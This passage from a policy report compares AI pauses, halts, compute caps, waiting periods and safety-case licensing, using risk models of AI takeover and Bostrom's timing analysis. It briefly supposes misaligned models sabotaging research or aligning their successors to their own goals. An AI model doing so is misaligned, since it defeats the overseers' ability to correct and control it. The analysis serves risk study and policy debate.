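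A temporary halt would leave nearly the same risk as the graded policy. If capabilities were frozen for three years while safety work continued at its usual level, and development then resumed at full speed, the risk would be about 8%, a figure also calculated for this report. A halt imposed today would begin earlier than the freeze in the model, which starts only once AI can fully automate software engineering. It could therefore also avoid dangers from AI systems built before that point, which Gan does not count.

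### What happens when a pause ends

The replay depends on developers keeping their capability research small after the delay. If they immediately put half their compute back into it, the computing power that built up during the pause, called an overhang, allows a sudden burst of progress. In the model, compute quadruples during a twelve-month pause. If developers then return to the original share, progress is so fast that a pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only 5.2 months.

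An overhang does not always raise the risk. Setting safety productivity to zero makes the effect of speed easier to see:

change in *H* = state hazard added while waiting − state hazard avoided by moving faster afterwards.

Waiting through a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. After the pause, developers pass through each dangerous level faster than they would have, which avoids 0.201. The cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything about safety. If the pause starts later, waiting is more dangerous because the frozen model is more capable. The two effects cancel out for a pause starting at month 12.8, and a pause starting at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 points.

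These figures depend on step hazard being the same for each gain in capability, however fast developers make it. That is hard to believe if a burst of progress leaves developers no time to test one model before building the next. The present author calculates that the early pause would no longer reduce the risk if doubling the pace made each gain about 55% more dangerous, which is a modest penalty for speed. A larger penalty would make the pause harmful.

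A fast restart also leaves less time for safety research. One of Gan's twelve-month pauses moves the compute from capability research into safety, then resumes at the full research share, and leaves a 20% risk. A similar pause that starts six weeks earlier and is followed by a replay at the original speed leaves a 15% risk.

The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved. A planned restart could avoid this by limiting capability research to a small share of the larger compute stock. Growing compute can also be a problem before the agreement ends. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that it lets a country that advances secretly reach the frozen frontier sooner.

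### When the graded policy stops being nearly as good

The graded policy does well partly because the model assumes that delay works well. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan derives safety productivity from the judgement that a year of careful delay cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, so the 8% figure is not evidence for that judgement. Gan acknowledges that linking the 40% to a pause of this kind is a modelling assumption. If the pause cut the risk only to 50%, the fitted productivity would be about 30% lower, and moving compute from customers to safety would leave a 58% risk instead of 51%.

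For advocates of a halt, the model's most important assumption is that danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan suggests it might, because AI that surpasses top experts but remains under control could help align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people could rely on such help. The model's endpoint also falls short of superintelligence. If developers go on to build it, the most dangerous step may come after the period the model covers.

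In one case in Gan's work on safety compute, state hazard continues after the takeoff, starting at its level at the end of the takeoff and falling as safety research goes on at its usual share. Full-speed development then leads to catastrophe with a probability of 99.98%. Moving a constant share of customers' compute into safety lowers this only to 99.25%.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the policies that involve delay, both in the same case and with safety research half as productive. The present author calculated the figures for the freeze and the non-baseline figures for both delay policies. These calculations keep each policy's timetable and the underlying dangers unchanged.

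| Assumptions | Full speed | Cheapest "learn, then replay" | Stricter version | Permanent freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 8% | 2% | 1–3% |
| Danger continues after takeoff | over 99.9% | 31% | 5% | 1–3% |
| Half the safety productivity | 94% | 46% | 22% | 2–5% |
| Both changes | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% | 2–5% |

If danger continues, the policy that gives up the fewest services provides about 70% of the freeze's reduction in risk, instead of over 90%. The stricter version gives up 13% of five-year services and still reduces risk nearly as much as the freeze. If safety work is half as productive, the first policy provides only a little over half of the freeze's reduction, and if both are true, it provides almost none. The freeze is much less sensitive to these assumptions because it never exposes anyone to the more dangerous models.

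The last row is closest to what advocates of a halt believe, but it does not show that the halt must be permanent. If developers spent three and a half years using all their compute for safety research, then replayed the takeoff with all spare compute still in safety, the risk would be about 8%, again by the present author's calculation. Customers would go without AI services for five years. A delay that long would also far exceed the twelve months the scenario allows with a rival in pursuit, so it would need an international agreement. The case for an indefinite halt is stronger if safety research is even weaker than that row assumes, or if most findings from today's models are useless for superintelligence.

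Gan examined a moderate version of that second problem, in which half of the early knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff. The stricter policy would then need productivity to be 1.07 times the fitted value for both promises to hold, so it would fail at the fitted value. The loss would be larger if, as Scher and colleagues believe, the hardest alignment problems appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. In that case, a longer delay would help only if researchers found a way to study those problems without building such systems.

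Finally, all these policies work in the model because the laboratory does what the regulator requires. Gan assumes that inspectors can tell safety research from capability research and measure the hazard well enough to enforce a limit on it. Otherwise, a laboratory could label capability work as safety research and use the delay to move faster. The freeze is easier to check because inspectors don't have to estimate how safe the next model would be, but its 1% to 3% figure also depends on full compliance everywhere. If developers break the halt or the graded rules, the comparison depends on how often they break each and how soon someone notices.

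## What licences, compute caps and threshold pauses would achieve

By December 2026 several graded proposals were specific enough for forecasters to estimate how much they would slow AI development. Most of the estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI improves once it does much of the research itself. The model estimates the delay to milestones such as the full automation of AI research or of nearly all white-collar work. Its figures are medians from wide ranges and measure delay rather than safety, so comparing these proposals with a halt also requires judging what the extra time is worth.

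### Waiting periods

The fourth of Amodei's five legislative principles would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor and no human intervenes or understands the result.

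annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. Developers save many versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints. A developer would file a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights with an auditor, and staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. Training could continue in the meantime. If the rule blocked training too, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would pile up unused. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance to counter another model that was already doing damage.

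Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model and found similar delays to superintelligence, of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait.

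The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to one model after another, and slower progress on each holds back the next. It is still short because researchers can keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles every six months and the pace of progress is proportional to it. A two-month lag then cuts the pace by about 21%. If the contribution doubles every two months, the same lag cuts the pace by half. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is improving fastest. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because a fast takeoff is more dangerous.

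In August, the project suggested a much stricter rule than Amodei's, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the developer's own researchers did, which would give the rest of society more time to react. A long lag would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals.

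### Caps on research compute

Another way to slow AI development is to limit the compute used for it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. They would have companies publish such figures regularly and independent auditors check them, then cap the share used for capability research, leaving the rest for customers, safety research and other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

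A cap works because research needs experiments as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If the amount of research labour stays the same, cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of compute reduces the pace under this formula to about 52% of its previous level. But AI systems supply much of that labour, and they need chips to run on. If labour shrinks in the same proportion as compute, the pace falls to about 23%.

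How well a cap works therefore depends on how much progress still relies on experiments. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The rest of the speed-up would then depend on compute, which a regulator can ration. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the length of tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. However, the model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, a possibility that worries most supporters of pacing.

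A percentage cap also gets looser as companies acquire more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about a year 15% of the total would be as much compute as the original 64%. A fixed limit would avoid this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting spending on research compute to a tenth of companies' end-of-2026 compute spending, or even to zero.

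Enforcement depends on knowing how the chips are used. Under the compute proposal, each company would log every job it runs, classify the job as capability research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of randomly chosen projects outside capability research. The fuller web version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), concedes that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown gives companies a strong motive to cheat. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%.

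Waiting periods need the same records. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could evade almost any such restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

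### Licensing by safety case

Unlike a cap or a waiting period, a safety case depends on how dangerous a particular model is. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause serious harm or escape human control. The regime Westover describes combines a licence with a threshold pause. Outside auditors would judge a company's safety case before the company deployed a model, and the company would have to halt development if they found the argument unconvincing.

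Amodei's first three principles, on risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators, come close to licensing. Companies would repeat the risk assessment each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and the evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they have complied with the rules. Liability gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum standard, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe so severe that no one could sue afterwards.

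The AI Futures Project proposed going further, with a legal ceiling on the risk each company poses over a coming period, measured as a weighted average of estimates from several independent assessors. In August the project called this its best guess at the ideal regime, because it rewards any measure that makes AI safer. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself could stay under the ceiling by withdrawing the model and fixing the problem, whereas a compute cap would only slow the company down. The ceiling would also tighten late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest.

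Gan's model is based on the 75% and 40% figures from this proposal, where they are an example and not a forecast. The project said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is and how fast a takeoff would be. It assumed the United States would stay ahead of China and derived an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

That monthly figure fits an 18-month takeoff, the example's length for development at full speed. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 42% in that time. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the total would rise to about 60%. To keep it at 40%, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month. A ceiling that slows development therefore needs a lower monthly limit to keep the total risk the same. According to the project, 1% is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where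 American rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Much of what such a regime would need does not exist. METR already assesses some companies' models with their consent, but its reports give no numerical estimates of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposals for regulation specified how federal law should override state law far more fully than they specified the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan needs.

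American legislatures have made little progress either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the think tank CSIS of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Several of these laws require companies to publish their safety practices, which Amodei has said is no longer enough.

### Whether approval would stop a dangerous model

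Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to make judgements with no principled basis about complicated documents, while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that in most realistic attempts companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

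Even a good test could trigger a pause too late. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. A company with poor security can also create danger before it has a model that would fail a test, because rivals or criminals can steal its methods and build the dangerous model themselves. Promises to stop later also make international agreement harder, because other countries have little reason to believe them, and a pause that arrives without warning leaves little time to negotiate.

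The objection comes from inside the AI Futures Project, three months after the project described a risk ceiling as the ideal. The two positions differ mainly on timing. In its August proposal, the project had already said that a ceiling would take time to prepare and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Westover wants governments to curb research immediately by simpler means, such as a six-month lag, and use the time gained to develop the science of risk assessment.

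In an essay published the same day, Amodei disagrees with Westover about how much people can learn before they reach the edge. He argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide even the extra year or two.

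Amodei can also say that his plan does not rely on safety cases alone, since the waiting period would apply even to a model that had passed every test. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has a similar view. According to elifland and romeo, he would rather block a company's internal use of a new model than reallocate compute, mostly as part of a regime based on risk assessment. Under ordinary licensing, a company can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Blocking internal use addresses that weakness, but it does not help assessors decide when to lift the block.

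Lifland accepts much of Westover's criticism but still thinks the government should be able to block models. He argues that disputed judgements are unavoidable at present, but that a public authority would make them better than companies weighing the risks and benefits of their own products. This is a sound reason to prefer licensing to nothing, but it gives no reason to expect licensing to remove most of the danger.

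Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, challenges Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that competent operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones. Evidence from current models cannot settle this if, as advocates of a halt believe, the worst failures appear only in systems powerful enough to make recovery impossible.

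Uncertainty about timing is also a problem for a halt. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that an absolute pause is unwise because nobody can tell when the critical period will come. A pause that starts too early takes place when safety work achieves less, and it stops people from learning how close the danger is. The version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes controls that a government can adjust: a hard cap on total research compute, a tax on use below the cap that rises with the amount used, and a separate limit on any single training run. The argument works against a short pause, but an indefinite halt would cover the critical period whenever it came, provided the halt lasted.

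### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Voluntary policies give some idea of how threshold pauses hold up under pressure. OpenAI still has such a policy, but in February 2026 Anthropic, an early adopter of scaling policies, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited this decision against the company. Amodei now promises to stop if the company ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely, but the promise includes no test that an outsider could check.

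Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed training by six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so it was a precaution rather than a threshold pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

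In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the company's other research continued, so its researchers could keep improving their methods while the training run was on hold. The estimate leaves out any gains in the company's security, which may matter more than the lost days. Even so, a visible sacrifice by one company may do little to slow the technology.

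These cases are weak evidence about what a law could do, because a company that stops alone suffers all the losses from stopping and gets only part of the benefit. They are better evidence about unenforced commitments, which Christiano and METR said in 2023 would need to be backed by regulation. Anthropic's change of policy supports that view.

### The share of a halt's benefit

Few people have estimated the risk under several regimes at once. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did so for five levels of political will:

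- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B: the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company works with limited compute and little support.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

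Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A is a graded regime because development continues throughout, and on these figures its risk is about nine-tenths lower than Plan E's. Some of the difference may come from the conditions that make each plan possible, since countries whose governments can cooperate for ten years would probably also have more careful companies. Greenblatt nevertheless advised people to work mainly on Plans C and D, which need far less political will.

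The proposals of 2026 would gain much less time than Plan A. To compare them roughly, suppose that full-speed development carries a 75% risk, that a year of delay cuts it to 40%, and that each month of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining cumulative hazard, about 8%. Suppose also that a permanent worldwide halt would leave a 2% risk, the middle of the range calculated earlier from Gan's model. The delay estimates are for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, except that the estimate for the cap is for the intelligence explosion and the one for the training run is for dangerous capabilities in general.

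| Proposal | Estimated delay | Remaining risk | Share of the halt's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | just under 75% | under 1% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 72% | 4% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 60–65% | 14–21% |
| 15% cap on research compute | about a year | 40% | 48% |

The last row follows from the assumption about a year of delay, which started as an invented example. If each month removed only half as large a fraction of the risk, the cap would leave a risk of 57% and provide about a quarter of the halt's benefit. The calculation also assumes that every month is well spent. It leaves out testing, better security and well-timed licence refusals, any of which could make a graded regime safer than its delay alone suggests.

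On these figures, none of the four is close to the 90% reduction that Christiano had in mind, and Amodei's waiting period would provide at most about a fifth of the benefit of a worldwide halt. Gan's "learn, then replay" policy did far better with the same year of delay because it also moved large amounts of compute into safety research and kept capability research small afterwards. A cap could do some of this if the law specified where the freed compute went. The AI Futures Project's August plan specified this, reserving 70% for customers and 25% for safety work. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work, so that they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research.

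If the United States acted alone, a full halt would add little delay beyond a 15% cap. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely, and that any purely domestic slowdown could therefore gain at most about a year. A 15% cap would use up nearly all of that time. The project estimates that international agreements could gain years, and potentially decades. The largest gains in safety would therefore come from extending limits to other countries, whether through a halt or something like Greenblatt's Plan A.

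## Deaths and illness while superintelligence is delayed

An international agreement might delay superintelligence by years or decades, and in that time people would die whom better medicine could have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest argument for counting those deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

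His analysis takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. Including the interests of future generations could change the answer completely.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

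(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If those longer lives were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

This calculation does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom told a critic that this reading would be highly misleading, because the model ignores how people share the gains and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. At a 97% risk, almost everyone who took the gamble would die at once, and the average stays at 40 years only because of a small chance of an enormously long life. The choice is also artificial, because even Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and their dispute with Bostrom is mostly about how long to wait.

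### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk faster than people die. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. If safety research lowers that probability at rate *r*, it is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) after *t* years. For a 10% yearly fall, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

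The expected remaining life of someone alive today is then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk has fallen to *p*. Waiting another year lowers it by about *rp* and gives people one more year of ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁ as a fraction of 1,400 years. But a share *m*₀ of them die during the year and lose their 1 − *p* chance of a long life. The best time to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal:

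*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Setting *p* equal to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) and solving for *t* gives the best delay:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 18.6% (0.0243/0.1304), which takes about 9.4 years. By the present author's calculation, life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with a launch after 9.4 years. A thirty-year wait would reduce the risk to 2%, but life expectancy would be only about 670 years, because so many people would have died in the meantime.

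A starting risk of 5% is already below 18.6%, so the best choice is to launch immediately. Launching immediately is also best if the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year. Another year of research would then remove about half a percentage point of risk, and at that level of risk it would have to remove about 1.2 points to outweigh the deaths during that year. The table gives Bostrom's results for several other cases.

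| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is best when the danger from superintelligence is great and safety research makes slow but real progress. Faster research would make such a long delay unnecessary. If research makes hardly any progress, people die during the delay and superintelligence becomes little safer.

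Someone who largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this model and still support a halt lasting decades. For a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 36 years if it falls by 1%, and 58 years if it falls by 0.1%. If the risk never falls, the best choice is never to launch. Deaths from delay are therefore a much stronger argument against a long halt for someone who thinks the risk is 20% than for someone who thinks it is 99%.

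The model also supports a longer delay than the main proposals of 2026 would provide. If the risk started at 75% and each year of delay cut it by the same proportion as the first year does in the AI Futures Project's example, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be 4.8 years, by this report's calculation. The risk at launch would then be about 4%. A 4.8-year wait is nearly five times the delay expected from a 15% cap on research compute.

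### Pausing late instead of early

Bostrom's multiphase model drops the simple formula's assumptions that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. In the first phase, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and their work lowers the risk by 5% or 10% a year, depending on the scenario. Once developers have AGI but have not deployed it, researchers can test the real system and use it to speed up their work. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

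Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 50%, and both variable rates are 5%. The best pause then begins when AGI arrives and lasts 1.3 years. The present author calculates that the risk would be 39% when AGI arrived and 20% at launch. Like many of the best pauses in Bostrom's other scenarios, this one ends when the assumed rate of progress drops from 25% to 5% a year. The recommendation to pause briefly therefore depends heavily on a guess about when research on a finished AGI would slow down.

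If developers could also speed up the first phase, the best plan in this scenario would be to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is close to the opposite of a full halt, which would stop development while the systems are still weak.

Gan's model supports pausing early unless much of what researchers learn from weaker systems later becomes useless. It reaches a different conclusion from Bostrom's partly because it counts state hazard. In Bostrom's basic model, AI causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so an AGI kept in a laboratory for a year cannot escape or be stolen. Bostrom also considers a variant in which the world's death rate doubles once AGI is available, for instance because of new weapons or war. With a starting risk of 80% in the same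 scenario, the doubling shortens the best pause from 2.2 years to 1.3. The variant still leaves out the possibility that the system takes control during the pause, which is what advocates of a halt fear most.

Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, which makes it resemble a threshold pause. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous one usually fails but sometimes passes. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses to launch or keep working.

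The first test would come after about two months, when the average estimated risk had fallen from 50% to 40%. By this report's calculation, a failure would raise that estimate to 64% and a pass would lower it to 24%, so a single pass could not show that a system is safe.

With AGI five years away and slow early progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI is available now, testing allows an earlier launch on average, at slightly higher risk. The overall gain from testing never exceeds 4%, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that reveal little. Even the best policy with tests launches at an average risk of between 4% and 21%, depending on the scenario. Most people who propose threshold pauses would presumably want a much stricter trigger.

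Bostrom says none of these models supports a particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways in which a real pause could backfire.

### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

Many people care less about benefits that are centuries away. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the later part of a 1,400-year life worth very little today. He also considers that life after a successful launch might be twice as good. He models risk aversion with a standard formula in which a life of value *x* has utility proportional to *x*^0.74, so doubling the value of a life raises its utility by only about 67%.

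The table adds these assumptions one at a time. Bostrom calculated the waits, and all the tolerable risks except the first were calculated for this report.

| Assumptions | Highest tolerable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait for a 50% risk falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
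| Adding risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years |

The best wait changes by only a few years, but the tolerable risk changes a great deal, which affects the case for a permanent halt. In the basic model, a permanent halt is better for existing people than a graded regime only if the graded regime leaves a risk of at least 97%. With a 3% discount rate, that threshold falls to 44%. On the rough figures used earlier, a 15% compute cap would leave a risk of about 40%, only slightly below the lower threshold.

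Discounting can favour a shorter wait as well as a longer one, because an impatient person also wants a much better life after launch to start sooner. If life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait in the example from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill can't wait decades for a safer launch the way a healthy 20-year-old can. People whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch fails. Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, favours an earlier launch.

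An exception is the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and further years add little. This would favour a longer wait, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

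### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of everyone alive. Bostrom's model uses an annual rate of 2.5%, more than three times as high. He chose that rate because it gives the right average remaining life, but the model applies it equally to every year. Most people alive today are fairly young, so relatively few will die in the next few years and more will die later.

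This report recalculates the main example, a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, with lower death rates. With a constant death rate of 0.76% a year, the best wait is about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 6% instead of 19%. That rate is too low, because people would live another 130 years on average without help from AI. A more realistic version starts at 0.76% and raises the rate by 3.7% a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. The best wait is then about 15 years, and the risk at launch is about 10%.

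Using the realistic death rate also reverses one of the recommendations to launch at once. For a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice becomes waiting about seven and a half years. An immediate launch is still best for a 5% risk that falls by 10% a year.

If superintelligence could end all deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths it could have prevented. If that year lowered the risk of extinction from 75% to 40%, it would save an expected 2.9 billion lives. Ignoring the remaining risk, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Safety research could easily achieve that reduction when the risk is high, but not when the total risk is only 1%.

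The same figures give an estimate of *c*\_halt, the share of a good outcome that a halt gives up. At the more realistic death rate, a fifth of the people alive today would die during a twenty-year halt. If nearly all the value of a good outcome comes from the long lives that follow, *c*\_halt is about 0.2, twice the invented figure used earlier. If the rest of that example stays the same, the break-even probability of catastrophe rises from 23% to about 50%.

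### How quickly medicine would improve

Bostrom's results depend on superintelligence defeating ageing as well as curing particular diseases. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the best wait in his main example would be 19.5 years by my calculation, even with the high death rate he assumes. People would gain less from launching superintelligence, so they would have more reason to make it safe first.

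The gains would also take time to arrive. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, as Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!* Even at that pace, many of the treatments would come years after the AI. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide, though he gives no figures for how long this would take. Treatments designed by superintelligence would face much of the same delay, unless it could predict their effects well enough for regulators to drop the trials. A treatment for ageing is especially slow to test, since researchers have to see whether people who take it live longer.

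Suppose death rates stayed the same for ten years after a successful launch and then fell to Bostrom's low level. By this report's calculation, the best wait in the main example would increase by only about a month. The increase is small because the ten years start at launch, so delaying the launch by a year still delays the fall in death rates by a year. With a 3% discount rate the effect is larger, and the best wait increases from 11.3 to 14.6 years.

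A lag between the launch of superintelligence and the arrival of cures changes who would benefit from an early launch. Someone with five years to live gains nothing from a cure that arrives in ten, but could still die in a failed launch. This weakens Bostrom's argument that the old and the seriously ill should want superintelligence soonest. The strongest interest in haste would belong to people who expect to live just long enough to receive the treatments, and to anyone whose life superintelligence could improve before the cures arrived.

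Medicine would also improve during a halt, with help from existing models and any medical AI that the draft treaty's council exempted. Any resulting fall in death rates would make a longer wait easier to justify. If better medicine halved Bostrom's death rate, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years, again by the present author's calculation. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

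In his multiphase model, he also tests what happens if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years. An even longer pause isn't better because safety progress has become very slow by then, and because a 3% discount rate makes people impatient even when they are unlikely to die soon.

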